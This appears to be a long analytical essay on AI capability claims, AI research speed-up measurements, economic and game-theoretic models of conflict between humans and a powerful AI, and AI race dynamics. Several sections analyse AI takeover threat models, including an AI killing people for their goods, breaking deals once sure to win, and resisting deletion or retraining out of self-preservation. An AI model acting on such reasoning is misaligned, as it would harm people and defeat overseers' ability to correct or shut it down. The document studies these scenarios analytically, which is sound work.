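Claims about what machines can't do need the same scrutiny. Someone arguing about AI may assume that no machine, however intelligent, could solve a certain problem quickly. Some such limits are theorems, but others are conjectures that experts have relied on for so long that people easily mistake them for theorems.

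The *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was one of these conjectures. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a trillion for 40 switches. Better methods need fewer, but according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

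An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and the AI company Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm's exponent grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below c × n for any fixed c. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), there was also a simpler refutation by late November.

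Many other results had assumed the hypothesis. For example, it implied that finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another needs exponential time. Researchers have lost that reason for thinking the problem so hard, but it may still need exponential time because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The algorithm also gives no new results for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

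The computation needed to solve 3-SAT in practice has not changed either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version of the algorithm with the best theoretical bound simply tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The threshold is so high partly because log log n / √(log n), in the formula, shrinks slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and about 0.05 at Szeider's threshold.

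Because the hypothesis has been refuted, it can no longer be used to argue that AI could never solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly. But the refutation doesn't show that such puzzles can now be solved with little computation. That would take a practical algorithm, which would have to be discovered separately.

### What a measured speed-up measures

The best recent measurements of what AI already does look at how much it speeds up AI research. Even these soon mix the effects of technology with the effects of other factors, so measuring current AI may not avoid the need to speculate.

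OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, such as how much its researchers use AI agents, the process of research, and outputs. Success rates on particular tasks come closest to describing the technology. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeed in 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. The overall success rate depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Some researchers also run up bills of $23,000 a day using the agents, so a laboratory with less money might get much less research out of the same model.

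Measures of the overall pace of progress are less direct evidence about the technology itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

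*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is good evidence that Anthropic's faster progress did not come simply from buying more computers. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

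Even the part due to AI depends on what a company spends. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and improvements in software. For software alone to double the overall pace, it has to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery varies with the square root of their product. With the same computers, a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's guess for today is around ten times as much, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

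Suppose three companies have the same new AI model, which multiplies their researchers' labour by ten. If the first company's computing power for experiments stays the same, it makes discoveries √10, or about 3.2, times as fast as before. The second doubles its computing power and makes them √20, or about 4.5, times as fast. The third has to halve its computing power and makes them √5, or about 2.2, times as fast.

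## Would a more powerful AI take what humans have?

An AI that could take everything people own might not do it. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this situation, with outcomes that include extinction, taxation, a negotiated peace, war, and an economy that makes nothing for people. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* has the fewest assumptions and the bleakest result. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) gives the AI a reason to keep people working. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a theory of war from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask which laws could keep the peace. The model by Ely and Szentes doesn't involve an attack by either people or AIs.

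| Model | Main primitives | Solution concept | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Basic Economics-Style Model* | A fixed stock of goods, an AI that always wants more, and free, certain killing | Competitive equilibrium, plus the AI's best choice about killing | The AI kills everyone | People being worth more to the AI alive than their goods are |
| Thompson | People have to work for there to be anything worth taking | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | A patient AI takes only part, or pays | The AI doing as well without people |
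| Fearon and Goldstein | Each side's chance of winning and cost of fighting | A split that neither side would give up for war | Peaceful deals exist | A sudden shift in power, or disagreement about who would win |
| Salib and Goldstein | AIs are property, and attacking pays whatever the other side does | Nash equilibrium | Both sides attack | Large gains from trade |
| Ely and Szentes | Machines copy their own software, and buyers can't see it perfectly | Competitive equilibrium that survives small software errors | Machines make only machines | Buyers seeing the software perfectly and pricing it accordingly |

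The models also differ in how powerful the AI is. It is unstoppable in the first model and in most of Thompson's cases, and roughly a match for humanity in Goldstein and Salib's work. In Ely and Szentes's model, people can unplug any machine they choose.

### When killing is free

*A Basic Economics-Style Model* starts from the textbook model of trade without production. Every consumer owns some of each good, always wants more of everything, and trades at market prices. One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others and take their goods before trading begins. In equilibrium, the AI makes its best choice about whether to kill, any survivors buy the best bundle they can afford, and prices make demand equal supply for every good.

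The theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. Suppose the world contains 100 loaves and 100 logs, and the AI owns 60 of each. It might trade 10 loaves for 15 logs and end up with a mixture it likes better, but if it kills everyone, it gets all 100 of each. No trade can give it more of anything than exists, so peace is never better for it than killing, and is equally good only if trade would have given it everything anyway. The remaining step in the proof is to find prices at which the AI, now the sole owner, wants to hold exactly what it has.

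The author concedes that adding an option to kill feels almost like cheating, but defends the model as a baseline. The model shows that skeptics need to reject one of its assumptions. They could reject the assumption that killing takes no resources and always works, or the assumption that a living person is worth no more to the AI than the goods that person owns, which follows from the model's omission of production.

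A reader's comment under the post suggests also counting what people could go on producing. Suppose the goods people own are worth 40 to the AI, and trading with people would be worth 5 a year if it left them alone. If the AI values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the trade is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and the AI spares them. If it values them at 80%, the trade is worth only 25, less than the goods, so the AI kills people and takes what they own.

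What a more powerful AI would take also depends on how much it can use. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models an economy in which force replaces trade. People are ranked by strength, and anyone can take things from anyone weaker without using up any resources. But each person can consume only so much, so the strongest person takes the best bundle within that limit, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and the weak get what is left. If the AI in the example could use at most 70 loaves and 70 logs, it would take 10 of each from people and leave them 30 of each. *A Basic Economics-Style Model* is optimistic about building AIs that are satisfied with a limited amount, but predicts that AIs without such limits would outcompete them.

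Economists often object that other AIs would keep an AI that wanted to kill people in check, as people do with one another. The author replies that if each AI wanted people dead, they would find a way to cooperate and divide what they took. The model has only one AI, so it can't show who is right.

### An AI that lives off human work

The AI in Thompson's model wants zinc to make paperclips and cares nothing for people, who own the zinc. As long as governments can punish the AI for stealing, and would rather do so than tolerate the theft, it buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time.

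In the first of these cases, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs rule neighbouring areas and people can move. Suppose the local AI can either take everything once, which gets it 10 but makes people leave, so that it gets only 2 a year afterwards, or skim 6 a year, which is little enough that people stay. If it values next year at 90% of this year, skimming is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 and taking everything is worth 10 + 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 28. Skimming is at least as good as taking everything if the AI values next year at 50% of this year or more, since (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It needs a rival that steals less, and it collapses if the AIs collude.

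Thompson next considers a single AI that rules everywhere, leaving people no way to escape or counter it. The condition is the same as before, but the reason is different. People who have lost everything have little incentive to mine more zinc, so an AI that takes everything this year has less to take next year. The economist Mancur Olson used this argument to explain why a settled ruler taxes people whom a passing bandit would rob. Thompson accepts that this reasoning also covers slavery, in which case the AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education as long as doing so raised their output.

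In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows the solution from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 6 now. The AI will pay if it values something delivered later at 75% (6/8) or more of what the same thing would be worth now. Otherwise it leaves people living at subsistence.

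Thompson says that human welfare falls from each case to the next. People sell at market prices in the first, give up part of their output in the second, can't leave in the third, and have to live close to subsistence to be safe in the fourth. The algebra doesn't support the last step, because people who trade on credit receive the same payoff as people whose government can punish theft, which is the highest in the model. Thompson's ranking of that case is better supported if the AI is too impatient to pay.

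All the cases without punishment depend on the AI losing something when people stop working. If it could take the mines, run them with its own machines and earn 7 a year, it would have no reason to accept 6 a year in tax, however patient it was. Thompson replies with *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving others the work where their own advantage is smallest. The AI may mine better than people do, but its computing power may be worth more for designing starships.

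That is a good reason to trade with people if the alternative is to leave them and their land alone, but a weaker reason if the AI could use the land for something else. People need food, water, space and a breathable atmosphere. If a person supplies the AI with zinc worth 2 a year but lives on land where machines could earn it 3 a year after their own costs, the AI loses 1 a year by trading with the person instead of using the land.

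This also affects Thompson's warning about AIs that care only about the near future, which some researchers want to build so that they won't try to gain power. Thompson warns that such an AI would plunder where a patient one would tax, and thinks a digital mind that can live indefinitely would probably be patient. But patience protects people only if keeping them is the better investment. Replacing them with machines is also an investment, and a patient AI is more willing to invest. Suppose replacing people costs 50 this year and brings in an extra 10 a year from next year. An AI that values each year at 90% of the one before counts the extra income as worth 90, so it replaces them. An AI that values each year at half of the one before counts it as worth 10, so it leaves them alone.

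Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. This would work only if people had something the AI wanted.

### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Thompson's unstoppable AI faces no risk of losing. An AI that might lose, or might win only with heavy losses, has a reason to negotiate. Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

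Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing one year of the world's output, with the total set to 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cost the AI 0.05 and humanity 0.10. The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from war, and humanity can expect 0.1 − 0.10 = 0. Any split that gives the AI more than 0.85 and less than 1.00 is better than war for both. Humanity may still fare very badly in peace, since it would get less than 0.15 and possibly almost nothing.

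The deal depends on the two sides roughly agreeing about each side's chances of winning. If humanity thinks it has a 0.4 chance of winning, it expects 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30 from war and won't accept less. The AI still won't accept less than 0.85, so together they demand 1.15, which is more than the total of 1 available. In general, a deal exists only if the two estimates of humanity's chances differ by less than the combined losses from war, here 0.15.

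Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree often about their chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, no AI has fought humanity before, and each side would have an incentive to bluff. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile tools, and so be certain that humanity would win. Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AIs can do, which would help only if both sides believed the results.

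A deal can also fail when both sides know their chances exactly. Suppose they agree that the AI gets 0.90 and humanity gets 0.10, but by next year the AI has improved so much that it is certain to win a fight. Fighting would then bring it 0.95, so it would no longer settle for 0.90. Humanity would expect to lose 0.10 by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it.

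A commitment problem can lead to war when enough is at stake. Suppose the two sides divide each year's output for the next 20 years, with every year counting equally. A war this year would cause the same losses as before and decide who gets all 20 years of output. Humanity can expect 0.1 × 20 − 0.10 = 1.90 from fighting now, and the AI can expect 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 = 17.95. If the AI gave humanity a tenth of the output every year, humanity would get 2 and the AI 18, so both would do better than by fighting. But from next year the AI could stop sharing and humanity could do nothing about it. Before then the AI can hand over only this year's output, which is worth 1, less than the 1.90 humanity expects from war. Humanity therefore attacks, although it has a 90% chance of losing.

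Historians and political scientists call this *preventive war*. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a bomb. Goldstein thinks AI is especially likely to produce such shifts in power, because larger models keep getting more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may eventually improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it agreed to have an off-switch, as people would be if they agreed to let an AI improve itself.

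The speed of the shift makes a large difference. Suppose that in the 20-year example the AI's chance of winning rises by only half a percentage point, to 0.905. Humanity could then expect 0.095 × 19 − 0.10 = 1.705 from a war next year. It needs only 1.90 − 1.705 = 0.195 this year to be willing to wait, and the AI can easily give that much. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap the rate at which AIs improve, even if the cap does not limit how powerful they eventually become.

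A promise that people could check and the AI could not later change would also solve the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes abilities that AIs might develop for dealing with one another, including tools that verify an AI's commitments by inspecting its internals. People can't inspect a foreign government's intentions this way, so AIs might eventually be easier to trust than states. But verifying an AI's intentions today wouldn't bind a more powerful successor, unless the AI could also control what its successor was like.

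Even a real commitment problem doesn't make war certain. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A forecaster could use Fearon's model to argue that sudden AI progress makes war more likely, but not that it will cause one.

Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human power, on the grounds that a much more powerful AI wouldn't negotiate with humans, just as people don't negotiate with ants. In Fearon's model, an AI that has a 0.999 probability of winning and loses 0.001 of the total by fighting will accept no less than 0.998 of the total, so humanity can keep at most 0.002. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that share would be twice what the world produces now. If the AI is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting,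 humanity's share falls to zero, and the result is close to that of *A Basic Economics-Style Model*.

### Could contracts keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein also study AIs about as powerful as humans. They start from current law, which treats AIs as property. A company may therefore delete or retrain any AI whose goals differ from the company's, and the police and courts would help. This gives an AI that can plan ahead a reason to resist. The company would gain from shutting the AI down, but the AI's retaliation could harm anybody. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be destroyed.

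Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If humanity and the AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. As with the petrol stations in a single month, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to attack, although both would be better off at peace.

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people would then exploit AIs without destroying them. An AI that obeyed would get 1,500, rather than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would get 3,500, rather than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey and keep more than 3,000 to want the arrangement, which adds up to more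 than the 3,999 available. AIs would also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money every day.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Ordinary contracts could still help, because after many exchanges both sides would have much to lose from a war. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer.

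Suppose trade raises the payoff from mutual peace from 3,000 to 10,000 and changes nothing else. Attacking a peaceful partner brings only 5,000, so neither side gains by it. But if each expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response, because it brings 1,000 and staying peaceful brings nothing. Like the petrol stations when they met every month, the two sides now have more than one equilibrium. Trade makes peace possible, but something else has to lead each side to expect it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law can do this by giving both sides a shared expectation of how each will behave.

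*From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that it is too simple to model a unified humanity and a single AI, each with two possible moves. Salib and Goldstein anticipate this objection, arguing that millions of copies of one AI with identical goals might well act as one. That is a reasonable defence of treating AI as a single player, but humanity is harder to treat that way, because a government might attack an AI that thousands of companies were trading with, or a company might provoke an AI that the government wanted to leave alone.

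The gains from trade also have to last. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work long after AIs surpass them, so trade could remain worthwhile for longer than many expect. But if an AI expects to need nothing from people in ten years, the prospect of losing trade will do little to deter it from attacking them then. People who foresee this face the 20-year problem again.

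### Losing out without a fight

In Ely and Szentes's model, firms use machines and electricity to produce output. Software on each machine determines how much of its output is new machines and how much is goods for people, and every new machine gets a copy of the same software. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets. The model includes no attacks and no planning by the AIs.

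An efficient machine makes one machine to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to goods. Suppose it makes one machine and 2 units of goods, and a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 machines and 1.99 units of goods. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, the faulty line grows by 1% per generation while the efficient line only replaces itself. A faulty line that starts as one machine in a thousand is as numerous as the efficient line after about 700 generations. A gene that makes its carriers breed slightly faster spreads in the same way.

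If buyers can see a machine's software perfectly, prices can keep machines that copy themselves too much from outgrowing efficient ones. Buyers pay nothing for a faulty machine, so a firm that owns one can't sell the extra copies and cuts the machine's electricity. But if every machine sells for the same price, the faulty ones still spread, even when buyers can see the software.

Seeing the software almost perfectly isn't enough either. Suppose buyers can measure how many machines each machine has made, with an error of at most 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches that limit. An efficient machine can produce any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, so in equilibrium buyers treat all those readings alike. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detectable only if the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers then destroy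 all its copies, its lineage grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation.

Larger faults are easier to stop. If a machine makes 1.02 copies, buyers would catch it 2% of the time, which is just enough to stop it from spreading. Better measurement would let buyers stop smaller faults, but some faults would always be small enough to spread. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and that the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines.

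The proof assumes that measurement errors become gradually rarer towards the largest possible error. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, and buyers who destroyed its copies would stop it. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly a faulty line would spread. At 0.5% per generation, a faulty line that began as one machine in a million would take about 2,800 generations to catch up with the efficient line. That is 2,800 years if a generation lasts a year and 54 years if it lasts a week.

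Buyers in the model also look at only one reading for each machine. If they kept records of its relatives, they could average 10,000 readings, which would cut the typical error in the example from about 0.04 to 0.0004 and make an excess of 0.01 obvious. AI companies do keep records of which models they used to train others, although a company has less reason to publish those records if its own models are faulty.

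The final state is also odd, because machines and electricity are free and firms earn nothing, yet the people who own the firms and the electricity have nothing to consume. A government could cut off the power and start again with machines it had tested, but the model has no government, and each firm is too small to change the outcome alone. The result therefore depends on people failing to act together for a very long time. They might fail if they noticed the problem only after coming to rely on the machines for food, medicine and policing.

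### Which facts would choose between the models?

Whether an AI would have reason to bargain with people depends on how likely it would be to win a conflict with them and how much it would lose in the process. Engineers and soldiers can study this, at least for a specified AI with specified access to weapons, factories and computers. An AI that faced even a modest chance of being defeated and permanently switched off would have a reason to negotiate, provided it could do so without first revealing itself as a threat. If it were certain to win without losses, people's safety would depend on what it wanted and what they were worth to it.

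People's value to an AI depends on the cost of replacing them. Thompson's argument about a patient ruler and Salib and Goldstein's argument about trading partners hold only if human work brings the AI more than it could get from the land, energy and materials that keep people alive. The price of robots and the output of automated mines and power plants would be better evidence of whether it does than the AI's intelligence. People might be valuable partners while robots are scarce, then become an expense once robots can build more robots.

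People who expect a negotiated peace also need to show that power will shift slowly, or that people will be able to check an AI's promises and hold its successors to them. Ely and Szentes's result depends on whether people can trace how AI systems affect their successors and can shut down a faulty line of systems before they rely on it. Machines could crowd out production for people even while both sides kept the peace, so this danger could exist alongside any of the others.

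How AIs behave today is limited evidence of how they would behave with more power. In the 20-year example, the AI does better by keeping the peace this year, when it might lose a war, and breaking the deal next year, when it would be sure to win. An AI that has come to value trade with people would also keep the peace this year.

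## Does competition force a race to build dangerous AI?

An AI can threaten people only if somebody builds it, and many of those who could build it say they have no choice, because if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called any agreement to hold back "extremely unstable", because a country that fell months behind might never catch up.

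AI companies compete. The further claim that competition forces them to build something dangerous is an equilibrium claim, meaning that each company would do worse by stopping alone. Whether that is true depends on what the companies stand to gain and lose, including how much harm they expect the technology to do.

Suppose two countries each decide, once, whether to build a powerful AI. A country that builds loses 1. If it builds alone, it also takes 2 from its rival, but if both build, neither can take anything. These numbers come from an example about nuclear weapons in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. Suppose also that building risks a disaster that would hurt everyone. If one or both countries build, each has an additional expected loss of d, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do.

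| What the countries do | Payoffs | With d = 0.5 | With d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | 1 − d for the builder, −2 − d for its rival | 0.5 and −2.5 | −2 and −5 |
| Both build | −1 − d each | −1.5 each | −4 each |

With d = 0.5, building is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, building brings 0.5 instead of 0, and if the rival builds, building cuts the loss from 2.5 to 1.5. So both build and lose 1.5 each, although they would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the petrol stations face in a single month.

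With d = 3, each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, a country would lose 2 by building, so holding back is better. If the rival builds, a country loses 4 by building too and 5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both countries build and one in which neither does, and both prefer the second.

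The game changes at d = 1, where the expected loss from disaster equals a lone builder's gain. Raising d never makes holding back worthwhile against a rival that is sure to build, because in this game the disaster is then equally likely whether one side builds or both do.

### How sure would each side have to be?

When d = 0.5, assurance (good reason to believe that the other side will hold back) doesn't help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 0.5 by building. An agreement would need penalties, or the prospect of long-term dealings that cheating would spoil. When d = 3, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than 1/d, or one third. Inspections might provide that much confidence without penalties. When d = 1.2, the country would have to be more than 83% sure.

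The essay points out that fear of losing the race cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't change a country's best choice when its rival holds back. But it does mean that each country must be surer its rival will hold back before doing so itself. With d = 3, if a country that held back while its rival built would lose 10 instead of 2, it would have to be about 82% sure that its rival would hold back too. Aschenbrenner's fear could therefore keep a race going even between countries that would both rather stop.

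The value of d depends largely on how likely each country thinks a disaster is. If a disaster would cost each country 30, then d = 0.5 means a probability of about 1.7%, and d = 3 means 10%. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the essay, says deterrence can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and both Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given probabilities of at least 10%.

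The two countries may also disagree about d. If one thinks it is 3 and the other thinks it is 0.5, the second builds whatever the first does. The first can work this out, so it builds too. One country's belief that the danger is small is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other is convinced that the danger is large.

Racing may make the disaster more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who hurry have less time to do safety research with the systems available at each level of capability, so they reach the next level knowing less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose d is 0.5 when one country builds at its own pace and 3 when two race. A country that builds alone still gains 0.5, but one whose rival is building now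 loses 4 by joining in and only 2.5 by holding back. This is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one country convinced its rival that it would build no matter what, the rival would hold back, so both have a reason to seem reckless.

### How careless would the racers be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions teams would drop in a race to build AI. No team in the model can decline to build, so the model can't show that competition forces anyone to race.

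Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

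In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth es. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), and the teams take every precaution if µ/(en) is 1 or more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 2/5 and so face a 60% risk of disaster.

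The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowledge raises it too, because a team that learns it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity (e) is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer that chance of success to none. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could overtake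 it only by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is then 70%.

That result relies on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between two states in which luck matters less as a number called decisiveness rises. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 99% of the time when decisiveness is 50, but only 65% of the time when it is 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning, so states that learn they are close together cut fewer corners, while states that learn they are far apart still have less need to cut them. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

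Emery-Xu and colleagues include the American missile programme among their historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented the rush. The model fits this case, but the researchers chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases don't test the model.

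It also matters who would suffer from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a developer that skips precautions moves faster, but only that developer risks losing its gains. People don't always behave prudently even when the risk is their own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants made fewer unsafe choices when the private risk was high, but those who fell behind tended to make them. How much risk participants said they liked to take predicted little about their choices.

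### Companies that can slow down

Companies can also change speed along the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

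Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 per unit of time and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Whether all-out racing or lasting restraint is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, roughly the average rate of disaster that racing firms would face. Only racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and only restraint is if it is above 1. In between, both are, much as in the stag hunt. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5% more by racing on than by slowing until the rival catches up, though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

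Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that can hide their progress until they release a product. A firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is low, firms race even if they can see each other's progress immediately. If it is high, they can sustain restraint however long the delay. At intermediate levels, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, so this is the range where an inspector inside the company would help.

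Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose the scenario's racing speed. The results are therefore not forecasts or evidence that competition causes the racing, and the model is more useful for comparing remedies. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it, and the industry gets much less safety than under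 a rule for all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

In the same model, laboratories that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are but not what their rivals know, so the leader still has a lead to protect. Sharing only bad news could even speed up a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) points out that advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often, so a warning also reveals progress. Suppose 30% of laboratories find such a capability, and 70% of those have passed a major milestone, compared with 20% of the rest. A warning then raises a rival's estimate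 that the laboratory has passed the milestone from 35% to 70%, so the rival learns that the work is dangerous but also that it may need to catch up.

### Deterring a rival with sabotage

A country that doesn't fear a disaster might still hold back if it expected others to wreck its project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. A country that tried to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would face sabotage, from cyberattacks to missile strikes on its data centres. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a detailed critique, distinguishes the proposal's claim that a crude form of MAIM is already the default from its claim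 that governments should deliberately build a better one, with agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

MAIM would be an equilibrium in which nobody tries because everyone expects an attempt to fail. It assumes that:

- rivals can recognize an attempt, because training needs huge and conspicuous data centres;
- a limited attack can stop the project without starting a general war;
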